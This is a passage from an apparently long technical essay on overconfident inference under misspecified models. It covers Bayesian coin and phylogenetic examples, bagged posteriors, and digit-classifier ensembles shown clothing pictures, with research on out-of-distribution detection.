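Even without an exact tie, the data can strongly favor the worse hypothesis. Yang and Zhu also compare 42% with 60%, where the first hypothesis is closer to the truth and must eventually win. After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still has more than 99% probability in about 15% of datasets. The chance of this is above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

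They also worked out the general case of two models that are equally right or equally wrong. As the data grow without limit, there are three possible outcomes, which they call good, bad and ugly. In the good outcome, the posterior probability of a model approaches a sensible value, such as one half, in essentially every dataset. This happens only when the models are identical or overlap where they fit best.

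In the bad outcome, the probability varies from dataset to dataset, however large the datasets are. One example is a fair balance with random measurement errors. One model assumes the balance reads too low by some unknown amount, and the other assumes it reads too high. As data accumulate, the estimated bias approaches zero under both models, so they come to make the same predictions. If the models have the right noise level, the posterior probability of either one is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This may do little harm in practice, since anyone who looks at the estimated bias will see that it is close to zero.

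The coin shows the ugly outcome, in which each model's probability goes to 0 in half of the datasets and to 1 in the other half. This happens when the models are equally wrong but make different predictions even at their best settings. Giving the models adjustable parameters does not prevent it.

### Evolutionary trees

A phylogenetic tree is a branching diagram that shows the order in which species split from their common ancestors. To infer one, biologists line up the same genes from several species so that each column, or site, contains the corresponding DNA letter from every species. A statistical model of these data combines a tree with a substitution model, which gives the rates at which one letter replaces another. The length of a branch is the expected number of replacements per site along it.

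Each internal branch of an evolutionary tree divides the species into two groups. Its posterior probability is the total probability of all the trees that contain it, given the data, the prior and the substitution model. Software usually estimates this by drawing thousands of trees from the posterior and calculating the fraction that contain the branch. The posterior probability of a branch therefore measures agreement within an ensemble of trees. These trees usually share a substitution model, which is always a simplification, so even the hypothesis with the true tree is wrong as a description of the data.

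These probabilities tend to be very high. Yang and Zhu recall that the first such calculation, in 1996, gave a tree of five apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 sites. By 2018, most branches had a probability of 100%, so biologists commonly reported only the probabilities below that.

Researchers first studied the problem with simulated star trees, in which all the species split from one ancestor at the same moment. The star tree corresponds to the fair coin. Researchers generate sequences from it, then calculate the posterior probabilities of the three trees that contain an internal branch, leaving out the star tree. The data do not favor any of the three, so many biologists expected each probability to approach one third. Instead, the probabilities vary between datasets, and one tree sometimes gets strong support, a result known as the star-tree paradox. In *The Bayesian 'star paradox'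 persists for long finite sequences*, Steel and Matsen proved that strong support for one tree remains possible even in very long sequences, where some researchers had suggested the paradox would disappear. *Priors for the Bayesian star paradox* (2009) extended the proof to a wider range of priors.

Yang and Zhu point out that earlier theoretical work on the paradox had assumed the correct substitution model. Under that assumption, each of the three trees matches the star tree when its internal branch has length zero, as in the example of the balance. Yang and Zhu simulated a more realistic case with four species. Some sites evolved faster than others, but the analysis used the Jukes–Cantor model, which has a single rate for all sites and all kinds of change. The best-fitting internal branch was then about 0.01 changes per site instead of zero, so the three trees were distinct and equally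 wrong, like the two hypotheses about the coin. They simulated 1,000 datasets at each of five sequence lengths. From the shortest sequences to the longest, one tree got more than 99% probability in 8%, 45%, 77%, 92% and 97% of the datasets.

They then gave the true tree a very short internal branch, so that it was slightly less wrong than the other two trees. One of the wrong trees got more than 99% probability in 4% of datasets with 1,000 sites and 17% with 10,000, so more data at first made confident errors more common. The share then fell to 10% with 100,000 sites and to zero with a million.

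### Conflicting trees for the same whales

The true tree is unknown for real species, but incompatible results can still show that some of the probabilities are wrong. *Empirical evaluation of a prior for Bayesian phylogenetic inference* (Yang, 2008) analyzed 12 mitochondrial genes, totaling 10,605 DNA letters, from 12 baleen whales, the sperm whale and the hippopotamus. The uncertainty was mostly about four lineages, represented here by the minke, fin, blue and gray whales. For each substitution model, the table shows which two of these lineages are closest relatives in the most probable tree. The last column gives that tree's bootstrap support, the share of resampled datasets in which it fits best.

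| Substitution model | Closest relatives | Posterior probability | Bootstrap support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, one rate (Jukes–Cantor) | fin and blue | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| DNA, several rates, varying by site | fin and gray | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| The same, with separate settings for each codon position | fin and gray | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Codons (groups of three letters) | blue and gray | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Amino acids, same rate at all sites | fin and blue | 0.72 | 0.28 |
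| Amino acids, rate varying by site | fin and minke | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The fin whale's closest relative among the four cannot be both the blue whale and the gray whale, so at least one of the trees given a probability of 1.00 is false.

The measures of fit resemble those for the coin. Replacing the Jukes–Cantor model with the next one in the table raised the log-likelihood, the log of the probability of the data at the best settings, by more than 8,000. Under any single model, the best tree led the runner-up by at most 6. A lead of 6 means odds of about 400 to 1, but it is tiny compared with how poorly the Jukes–Cantor model, the simplest one, fits the data under every tree.

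### Richer substitution models

One reply is that biologists should use better substitution models. Morrison (2010), in *Bayesian posterior probabilities*, summarizes supporting simulations by John Huelsenbeck and Bruce Rannala, who concluded that posterior probabilities were correct when the analysis used the model that had generated the data, and much too large when it used a simpler one. Morrison disputes the first conclusion, arguing from the same simulations that the probabilities were still slightly too large with the right model and that the excess grew with sequence length.

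Yang doubts that more complex models are enough. In a smaller, five-species version of the whale data, the probability of the leading tree rose from 0.93 to 0.98 to 1.00 as the DNA models became more complex. Averaging over several substitution models would not help much either, because the one that fits best would get almost all the weight. A better model removes errors caused by ignoring a particular feature of evolution, but nobody expects a substitution model to be exactly true. When the dataset is large, a small misfit can still determine which of several nearly tied trees is favored.

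Another proposal is to give the star tree some prior probability, which is like adding 50% heads as a hypothesis about the coin. This resolves the paradox when the substitution model is right. Yang and Zhu object that simultaneous splits may not be biologically plausible. The proposal would also fail in their simulation with the wrong substitution model, where each of the three trees fits better with an internal branch of 0.01 than with none. Large datasets would therefore favor those trees over the star tree, even though the star tree is true.

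### Averaging over resampled data

In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) keep the same hypotheses but change how the learner computes their probabilities. They apply bagging to the posterior, so the learner calculates a posterior from each of about 100 resampled datasets and averages the results.

Sets of 10,000 tosses resampled from the coin dataset with 5,050 heads have on average 100 more heads than tails, with a standard deviation of 100. About 84% of them contain more heads than tails, and nearly all of these give 60% a probability close to 1. Most of the remaining 16% give it a probability close to 0. The average probability is about 0.84, whereas the ordinary posterior probability differs from 1 by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Each resampled dataset still produces an overconfident posterior, but not always in the same direction, so the average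 is less extreme.

Across many datasets from a fair coin, the bagged probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 10,000 tosses, one hypothesis gets a bagged probability above 0.99 in about 2% of datasets, compared with 91% under the ordinary posterior. Smaller resamples reduce the variation further. If each contains 1,000 tosses, the bagged probability of the 60% hypothesis in the example falls to 0.62, and in 95% of datasets it lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. Huggins and Miller prove that the bagged probability approaches one half if the resample size grows more slowly than the dataset size but faster than its square root. For a dataset of size N, they recommend resamples of size N^0.95 by default, and suggest N^0.75 when the models are probably quite wrong and data are plentiful.

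Bagging does little harm when the true hypothesis is in the class and the dataset is large. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, 10,000 tosses yield about 2,000 more heads than tails, and practically every resample favors the 60% hypothesis. With less data, bagging makes the posterior less extreme. If 12 of 20 tosses are heads, bagging with resamples of 20 lowers the probability of the 60% hypothesis from 0.84 to 0.74.

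Huggins and Miller also tested the method on the whale genes. For each analysis they took the set of trees that accounted for 99% of the posterior and measured how much the sets from different analyses overlapped. The sets from the ordinary posteriors under Jukes–Cantor and under a more general DNA model had no trees in common. With bagging and full-sized resamples, the overlap was between 38% and 51%. When they split the DNA sites into two halves and used Jukes–Cantor on both, the sets from the ordinary posteriors again had no trees in common, and those from the bagged posteriors overlapped by 21% to 32%.

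Such overlap could mean that bagging spreads probability over too many trees. One check is a comparison with the ordinary posterior under the most flexible DNA model in the study, which put 99% of its probability on two trees. The ordinary Jukes–Cantor posterior gave those two trees almost no probability, but the bagged one gave them between 27% and 39%. The results for amino acids were less encouraging, since the overlap between the two halves stayed below 2% even with bagging. The theory also assumes that observations are independent, which neighboring sites in a gene may not be.

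### When every sample supports the same wrong tree

Bagging helps with the coin because the winning hypothesis changes from one resample to the next. Suppose instead that the two hypotheses are 40% and 42%, another pair that Yang and Zhu consider. Both are too low, but 42% is closer to the truth. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the log-odds in favor of 42% average 74, with a standard deviation of about 4. Almost every resample therefore favors 42%, and the bagged posterior is as certain of this wrong hypothesis as the ordinary posterior is.

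Trees can have the same problem because of long-branch attraction. Lineages that have changed a lot sometimes end up with the same letters by coincidence. If the substitution model underestimates how often this happens, the analysis tends to group them as if they had inherited the similarity from a common ancestor. Longer sequences contain more such coincidences, so they strengthen the support for the wrong tree.

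Long-branch attraction is central to a dispute over whether sponges or comb jellies, which are gelatinous marine predators, were the first to split off from all other animals. *Extracting phylogenetic signal and accounting for bias in whole-genome data sets supports the Ctenophora as sister to remaining Metazoa* reported maximum support for comb jellies in every maximum-likelihood analysis, which looks for the best-fitting tree. *Exploring genome gene content and morphological analysis to test recalcitrant nodes in the animal phylogeny*, which used the presence or absence of genes, gave a posterior probability of 0.99 to the branch that unites all animals except sponges. That branch implies that sponges split off first, so at least one of the two results is wrong.

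Kapli and Telford (2020), in *Topology-dependent asymmetry in systematic errors affects phylogenetic placement of Ctenophora and Xenacoelomorpha*, simulated 100 datasets in which sponges had split off first and different sites favored different amino acids. A model that ignored the differences between sites wrongly placed comb jellies first in 98 of the datasets, almost always with high bootstrap support. A model that allowed for the differences recovered the right tree in 88. When they simulated data in which comb jellies had split off first, both models recovered the right tree every time.

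These rates show how strong the evidence from a result is, if real evolution resembles the simulations. Under the simpler model, a tree in which comb jellies branched off first is almost as likely when it is false (98%) as when it is true (100%), so finding one is almost no evidence about which animals branched off first. Under the richer model, the same result is about eight times as likely when it is true. Kapli and Telford could measure this only because they had generated the data and knew the true tree. They warn that real sequences may vary in other ways that the richer models also leave out.

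The arrangement of genes on chromosomes is useful evidence here because it need not share the errors of substitution models. *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* found that sponges and other animals share several rearrangements that comb jellies lack. Such changes are rare and hard to reverse, so this favors the hypothesis that comb jellies split off first, even though Kapli and Telford's simulations had weakened the sequence evidence for it. But according to Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* (2026), the biologist Richard Copley has challenged the statistical significance of the shared rearrangements.

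Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King recently tried to settle the matter in favor of sponges by analyzing many datasets in many ways, looking for genes that gave consistent answers. Thorp (2026), in *Retraction of Research Article*, announced that *Science* was withdrawing their paper at their request. One reason was that unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies in the dataset had biased one of the scores. Casey Dunn, who helped find the errors, told *Nature* (in an article republished by *Scientific American*) that the corrected data strongly support comb jellies.

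## Digit classifiers shown pictures of clothing

In the coin and whale examples, the hypotheses were wrong about the data that made the learner certain. Digit classifiers, by contrast, can be almost perfect on handwritten digits, but an ensemble of them can still agree on a wrong answer when the picture shows something else.

The standard illustration uses two public datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 grayscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Fashion-MNIST has the same format. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021) describes it as 70,000 grayscale pictures in ten categories of fashion products, including sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. Because the formats match, a program written for digits accepts a picture of a boot without an error message.

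### One boot and ten scores

A digit classifier receives the boot as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer produces ten scores, one for each digit. The softmax function then turns the scores s₀ to s₉ into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Suppose the boot gets a score of 9 for "2", 5 for "7", 3 for "5" and 0 for each of the other digits. The exponentials are about 8,103, 148, 20 and 1. Dividing each by the total for all ten digits gives "2" a probability of 0.979, "7" a probability of 0.018 and "5" a probability of 0.002. The other seven digits together get less than 0.001.

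Because the formula divides by a total over the ten digits, the probabilities always sum to one, leaving none for "not a digit". Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, so lowering every score for the boot by 100 points would not change the probabilities. At best, 0.979 is an estimate of how likely the picture is to show a 2, given that it shows a digit. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, an interactive article from 2023, describes a shoe that a model labels as a "2" with 100% confidence.

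An ensemble combines several of these lists. Counting votes gives a digit, and averaging the probabilities gives another set of probabilities for digits, so no voting rule or number of members can produce "boot". The least misleading output it can give is a probability of 0.1 for every digit.

### Why networks become certain far from their training data

The closed list explains why the answer is wrong, but not why a network would be confident in it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a theorem about such confidence in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Most image classifiers of that period were built this way.

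A ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network is linear in pieces. Its input space divides into a finite number of regions, and within one region the score for digit k is

sₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ,

where vₖ contains one weight for each pixel and aₖ is a constant. Now multiply every pixel of a picture x by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one of them can never come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the scaled picture must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the score for digit k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ. The digit whose score rises fastest pulls ahead of the others by a margin that grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns that margin into a probability that approaches 1.

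For example, suppose that the constants are zero and that one digit leads each of the other nine by 2 points. Its probability is 1/(1 + 9e⁻²), or 0.45. Doubling the pixel values doubles the lead and raises the probability to 0.86. Multiplying the original values by five raises it to 0.9996.

The theorem holds for any starting picture except the rare ones for which two digits tie exactly. It also requires that no two digits have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

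The theorem applies to each member of an ensemble separately. Far enough out, every member assigns almost all its probability to one digit, so the averaged prediction approaches the members' vote shares. If three of five members favor "2" and two favor "7", the average approaches 0.6 and 0.4, and the mutual information approaches 0.97 bits. If all five favor "2", its average probability approaches 1 and the mutual information approaches zero. The theorem does not determine whether the members will favor the same digit.

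It also does not apply directly to pictures, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far a picture can be scaled. But the digit network needed very little scaling. For pictures of random noise, Hein and colleagues found the smallest factor that brought the network to 99.9% confidence, and the median was 1.5. They then moved the scaled pictures back into the permitted range of pixel values, and the network still had more than 95% confidence in its answer for 98.7% of them.

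In a radial basis function network, by contrast, the scores fade as the input gets farther from the training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data. A classifier that can only answer with a digit is therefore certain to be wrong about the boot, but it won't necessarily be confident.

### Measured confidence on clothing

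Hein and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, a standard design for images, on MNIST. It got 0.51% of the test digits wrong. They then measured its average confidence on several kinds of picture, and did the same for two networks that had also been trained on noise.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
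| Letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Clothing | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| Grayscale photographs | 0.492 | 0.105 | 0.101 |

After ordinary training, the network was clearly less confident on clothing than on digits, but its confidence was still far above the 0.1 that ten equal probabilities would give. Some of its confidence on letters is reasonable, because a handwritten "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1. On photographs its confidence averaged only 0.492, but it reached 0.996 on some that looked nothing like a digit.

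An engineer might accept only answers above a certain confidence. A threshold that accepts this network's answers for 95% of digits also accepts its answers for 12.1% of clothing pictures and 37.4% of letters. If 1% of the inputs are clothing, about 0.13% of the accepted answers are for clothing. If 20% of the inputs are clothing, that share rises to about 3%, and it would be 9% if those inputs were letters instead.

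Hein and colleagues used noise to train a digit classifier directly to be less confident. Half of each training batch was ordinary digits, and the other half was random pixels or digits with their pixels shuffled. They blurred these noise pictures and then stretched them back to full contrast. On the noise pictures, the training penalized the network according to its highest probability, which pushed it to give all ten digits equal probability.

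In the worst-case version, an algorithm starts from each noise picture and changes every pixel by up to 0.3 to find the variant on which the network is most confident. The network then trains on that variant. An ordinary network's average confidence on such variants was 1.000, higher than on real digits. After worst-case training, average confidence was 0.162.

Neither network saw any clothing during training, yet both became much less confident about it. At the threshold that accepts 95% of digits, the share of clothing pictures accepted fell from 12.1% to 2.7% with plain noise and to 0.3% with worst-case noise. The share of letter pictures accepted fell only to 31.3%, even with worst-case noise. The test error on digits rose slightly, from 0.51% to 0.74% with plain noise and 0.66% with worst-case noise.

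In an ensemble of noise-trained networks, every member would give each digit a probability of about 0.1 on photographs. Disagreement would be close to zero even though the predictions were rightly uncertain, so an engineer would have to look at the total entropy instead.

### Ensembles shown letters and clothing

An ensemble can improve on a single network without extra training data. Google PAIR explains that little constrains a network's predictions on inputs unlike its training data, so different networks tend to be overconfident in different answers. If one member calls the boot a 2 and another calls it a 7, the averaged prediction is less confident than either.

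An ensemble that averages its members' predictions cannot be more confident than its members are on average, and it is as confident only if they all favor the same digit. An ensemble of five networks like the one Hein and colleagues trained would therefore have an average confidence of at most 0.654 on clothing, and less if the networks often favored different digits.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw this benefit in their test on letters. In that test they also compared their ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, which imitates an ensemble by running one network repeatedly with a random selection of its units switched off each time. For a cluster of letters, dropout's entropy was almost zero, meaning that it assigned nearly all the probability to one digit. Its entropy also rose much more slowly with added runs than the ensemble's did with added networks. In a further test on a mixture of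 digits and letters, they kept only the answers above a given confidence. At high thresholds, the ensemble's remaining answers were much more accurate than dropout's.

Other researchers reported worse results for ensembles. *TRADI* (2019) used the same two datasets and reports that deep ensembles, like dropout, were overconfident and gave wrong classes to non-digits with high confidence. Kardan, Sharma and Stanley (2021), in *Towards Consistent Predictive Confidence through Fitted Ensembles*, used ensembles of 50 networks to rule out too few members as the cause of poor results. They found that conventional ensembles failed to detect many unfamiliar pictures reliably. These findings are compatible with those of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, whose ensemble did better than dropout but still made some confident errors.

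In the more recent *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple digit networks, each with two hidden layers, and used mutual information to measure their disagreement on digits and on clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. The usual score for such a test is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random clothing picture produces more disagreement than a random digit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ensembles scored between 0.824 and 0.848, so in more than 15% of such pairs the digit produced more disagreement than the clothing picture.

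The single network of Hein and colleagues scored 0.972 on the same pair of datasets, using only its confidence. This suggests that a network's design can matter more than using ten networks instead of one. It does not show that ensembles are worse than single networks, because the two experiments used different network designs and training.

None of these studies reports the share of clothing pictures on which all members name the same digit with high confidence, which would measure how often agreement misleads here. The published figures leave a wide range of possible values. Suppose five networks each had a threshold that accepted 12.1% of clothing pictures. All five would accept fewer than one picture in 10,000 if they accepted pictures independently, and 1,210 in 10,000 if they all accepted the same ones. They would also have to name the same digit. The true share depends on how similar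 the networks' errors are.

The example therefore supports a limited claim. Members often disagree about clothing, and an ensemble is usually less confident there than a single network would be. Someone who shows a boot to five digit classifiers should not expect them all to answer "2". But the argument depends only on the pictures where they do agree, because an engineer who sees only the ensemble's output cannot tell these from ordinary digits.

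### A change of inputs or a misspecified class?

A critic could object that this has little to do with misspecification, because the class contains rules that misread only about one digit in 200 and the problem appears only when someone changes the inputs.

The objection is right that the functions are not too simple, since networks of this general kind can learn to tell garments apart. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* describes a network that reached 90.2% accuracy when trained on the seven Fashion-MNIST categories other than shoes. Regularization may give digit networks a common bias, but it is not why "boot" is missing from their answers.

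If the question is what the picture shows, the list of possible answers contains only digits, so the model class is misspecified on clothing even if it works well on digits.

A user might, though, accept ten equal probabilities as a way of expressing "not a digit". A softmax network can produce these, so in that case the class does contain an acceptable rule. But training on digits alone does not guarantee that the network learns this rule, because it can fit the digits perfectly and still give any output for a picture of a boot. The noise experiments support this reading, since the average confidence on clothing fell from 0.654 to 0.239 when only the training changed and the network's design and ten answers stayed the same.

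So the critic is right if the user only wants the classifier to express doubt, but not if the user wants to know what the picture shows. The critic also overlooks that engineers measure disagreement hoping to detect when the inputs have changed.

### Larger networks disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks trained on the same digits disagreed less about clothing, as measured by mutual information. They trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers, varying the number of units and the amount of training data. They had set out to test whether larger networks would disagree more, since more weights give a network more ways to fit the digits.

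On average, the networks disagreed more about clothing than about digits at every network size and with every amount of training data, but the gap narrowed as the networks grew. The results were worse for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, and tested on photographs of house numbers. Large networks trained on little data and small networks trained on a lot of data both disagreed less about house numbers than about the kinds of photograph they were trained on. In those two settings, using disagreement to detect house numbers was worse than guessing.

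Kirsch repeated the experiment on digits and clothing with networks of seven widths. The smallest had 64 and 32 units in its hidden layers, and the largest had 128 times as many. Two of the results seem to conflict:

| Width | Gap in average mutual information, clothing minus digits | AUROC using mutual information | AUROC using total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.188 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×4 | 0.169 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
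| ×8 | 0.144 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×32 | 0.099 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 0.100 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The gap shrank by almost half, but detection improved slightly, because AUROC depends only on how the pictures rank by disagreement, not on the amounts. Disagreement fell on clothing but fell proportionally more on digits, so the order held. An engineer who ranks pictures by disagreement therefore loses nothing by using wider networks, but one who keeps a threshold chosen on narrow networks when switching to wide ones could accept many more clothing pictures.

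Kirsch proposes that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble internally, an explanation that draws on an experiment with actual groups of networks. Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10, divided them into groups, and averaged the predictions within each group. The same 24 networks were used for every group size, so their diversity did not change, but averaging hid it. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, their averages became more alike, so the groups disagreed less on pictures of house numbers, and detection of these pictures became worse.

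If wide networks average internally in a similar way, their hidden diversity should be recoverable. Kirsch took one wide digit network and trained ten masks, each keeping a different selection of its units. The sub-networks had almost as much mutual information as an ensemble of ten separately trained networks of the same width. This result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges. Training rewarded the masks for being different, so the amount of disagreement must depend partly on the size of that reward. The recovered disagreement was also of limited practical use, because the total entropy of the ten sub-networks detected clothing less well than the original network's entropy did.

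Part of the decline comes from how the uncertainty measures are calculated. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) showed that disagreement cannot account for much of the uncertainty in a small ensemble of confident members. For example, if the averaged prediction of five members gives "2" a probability of 0.98 and "7" a probability of 0.02, the total uncertainty is 0.14 bits. Disagreement is greatest when four members are certain of "2" and the fifth gives "7" a probability of 0.1, but it still accounts for only 0.05 bits, about a third of the total.

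With ten members and the same average, disagreement can account for at most about half of the total. With 50 members it can account for all of it, since 49 can be certain of "2" and one of "7". Christensen and colleagues proved that this kind of arrangement gives the maximum when there are two possible answers. They conjecture that the same holds for more than two, and their simulations support this.

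They also trained networks with between 4 million and 41 million weights on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each time leaving out three of the ten classes and using them as the unfamiliar inputs. For MNIST, this test was closer to the letters than to the clothing. As the networks grew, the share of total uncertainty that came from disagreement fell to about 20%, but detection of the missing classes improved, as it had for Kirsch's wider networks. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share again and also improved detection. Christensen and colleagues regard the arithmetic limit as one of several causes of the decline in the share.

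### Whether disagreement adds anything

In Kirsch's results, the total entropy detected clothing slightly better than mutual information did at every width. Christensen and colleagues likewise found that the members' average entropy, which is supposed to measure random noise, often detected unfamiliar classes better than disagreement did. These results count against the usual interpretation, in which disagreement is the part of the uncertainty that reflects lack of knowledge.

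In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues measured a prediction's uncertainty as U(p) = 1 − Σ p(c)², which is zero when one answer has all the probability. With this measure, the uncertainty of an ensemble's averaged prediction equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between their predictions. If disagreement adds information about whether an input is unfamiliar, the variance should be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones with the same average member uncertainty.

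Abe and colleagues tested this with thirteen five-member ensembles, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The unfamiliar pictures showed the same kinds of object, but came from other sources or had distortions such as blur. Variance was higher on these pictures overall. When they compared pictures on which the members were equally unsure individually, the difference shrank to at most a few percentage points and was often not statistically significant. The additional disagreement came from the members being less sure individually, which can also be detected with a single network.

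Every picture in this test still had a correct answer among the classes the networks could choose from, so it did not test new classes. A boot shown to digit classifiers might produce disagreement that photographs from another source do not. The result also concerns networks trained in the usual way. But Abe and colleagues did find more variance on unfamiliar inputs, even after allowing for noise, in an example where they could do the Bayesian calculation exactly.

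If disagreement adds so little, something else must make ensembles better than their individual members at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) suggests that members make different mistakes when each uses its own confidence to sort pictures into familiar and unfamiliar. Combining them then gives a better detector, just as combining classifiers gives a better classifier. On this account, the ensemble has no advantage on pictures of boots that every member is confident about.

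### Giving the members different questions

Kardan and colleagues tried to make it harder for an ensemble to agree confidently on a wrong answer. In their "fitted ensembles", the members choose from different lists. One network chooses among the ten digits, another among the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9, and a third among 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–0. Two more networks use pairs of digits that are two apart.

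A digit's final probability is the lowest that any network gives to a group containing it. For example, when shown the boot, the first network might give "2" a probability of 0.98, while the second gives the pair 2–3 only 0.3. The final probability of "2" is then 0.3. The ten final probabilities don't have to sum to one, so they can all be low at once, which in effect lets the system answer "none of these".

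The change did not reduce accuracy on digits, which was 99.70%, against 99.65% for an ordinary ensemble. On unfamiliar pictures, five fitted ensembles totaling 25 networks did significantly better than 50 ordinary networks. But the method still depends on contradictions between networks trained on the same digits. If a boot has features that all of them associate with a 2, the first network chooses "2", the second chooses 2–3 and the third chooses 1–2. These answers don't contradict one another, so the ensemble accepts the boot as a 2.

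### Measuring distance from the training data

The alternative is to stop comparing members and ask how far a picture is from the training data. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, because two people's 7s can have few dark pixels in common. Most methods therefore use the network's features, which are the numbers in one of its later layers. For each digit c, the engineer computes the average features μ_c of the training pictures. The covariance matrix Σ describes how features typically vary around those averages. A new picture with features z then gets the score

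d = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

which is the squared distance to the nearest digit, measured relative to the usual variation. This is known as the Mahalanobis distance. The method needs only one network, and it can flag a boot that a whole ensemble would confidently call a 2.

Checking distance works only if the boot's features are far from those of every digit. Training rewards a digit network for separating 2s from 7s, not for preserving whatever distinguishes a 2 from a boot. In the worst case, the boot has the same features as a 2, so its distance from the digits is as small as a real 2's. Some researchers reduce this risk by constraining the network during training so that large differences between pictures remain in the features.

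Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is more basic. The engineer wants to know whether a picture comes from a different source than the training data. Confidence and entropy measure how unsure the network is about which label to choose, and feature distance measures how unusual the picture's features are. These measures often match the answer the engineer wants, but they can be wrong in either direction. For example, the network can be unsure whether a sloppy digit is a 4 or a 9, even though it was trained on such digits, and it can confidently call a boot a 2.

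They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network's representations of cats and dogs overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures to find out how much any feature-based method could achieve. A real detector could not be trained this way because it has no unfamiliar examples. They used four networks trained on ImageNet. On the harder sets of unfamiliar pictures, even this classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly.

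Choosing which features to use is also difficult. Keeping only the most relevant directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions depended on the unfamiliar pictures, so an engineer who does not know which pictures will arrive has no way to choose them. For one of the networks, the 32 directions that helped most with one set of new objects made detection worse for pictures of textures and for pictures of plants and animals.

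Li and colleagues extend the criticism to ensembles, larger networks, training on examples of unfamiliar inputs, and adding an extra class for "unseen" objects. They agree that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests, but argue that none addresses the engineer's question. They also report fundamental limitations in methods that model the distribution of the pictures themselves.

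The digit experiments support part of this criticism. Training with worst-case noise raised the AUROC for clothing from 0.972 to 0.998, but for letters it reached only 0.912, up from 0.883. A good score on clothing is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on letters, and a machine that reads postal codes is much more likely to encounter a letter than a picture of clothing.

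## Image classifiers on altered test sets

Many changes to a test set are milder than replacing digits with boots. The pictures may be foggy or come from a different hospital, but each still shows one of the classes the networks learned. The best evidence that agreement tracks correctness comes from test sets like these and from new pictures that resemble the training set.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

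Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design on the same pictures, but with different random starting weights or with the pictures presented in a different order. They counted how often the two networks gave different labels to new pictures, which can be done without knowing the correct labels. The share of pictures on which the two disagreed was roughly equal to the share that each got wrong. It could have been anywhere from zero, if their errors were identical, to twice the error rate, if they never erred on the same picture.

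The table gives averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. The first two rows are for networks trained on different pictures.

| What differed between the networks | Error on new pictures | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and random start | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Random start only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

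The error and disagreement rates were also close on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on photographs of house numbers. When the researchers varied the width or depth of the networks, even small changes in error came with changes in disagreement. The rates were less close for networks trained on the same pictures, whose error was up to about 1.3 times their disagreement.

Agreed answers can be wrong even when the disagreement rate is close to the error rate. For pairs that differed only in their random start, the two networks' error rates add up to 67.4%. Each picture on which they disagreed accounts for one or two errors, so the disagreements (30.7% of pictures) account for between 30.7 and 61.4 of those percentage points. The remaining errors come from pictures on which both networks gave the same wrong answer. Each of these counts as two errors, so they make up between 3% and 18% of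 the test set, and between 4% and 26% of the agreed answers were wrong. An engineer could have used disagreement to estimate how often a network erred, but not to conclude that a particular agreed answer was correct.

### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

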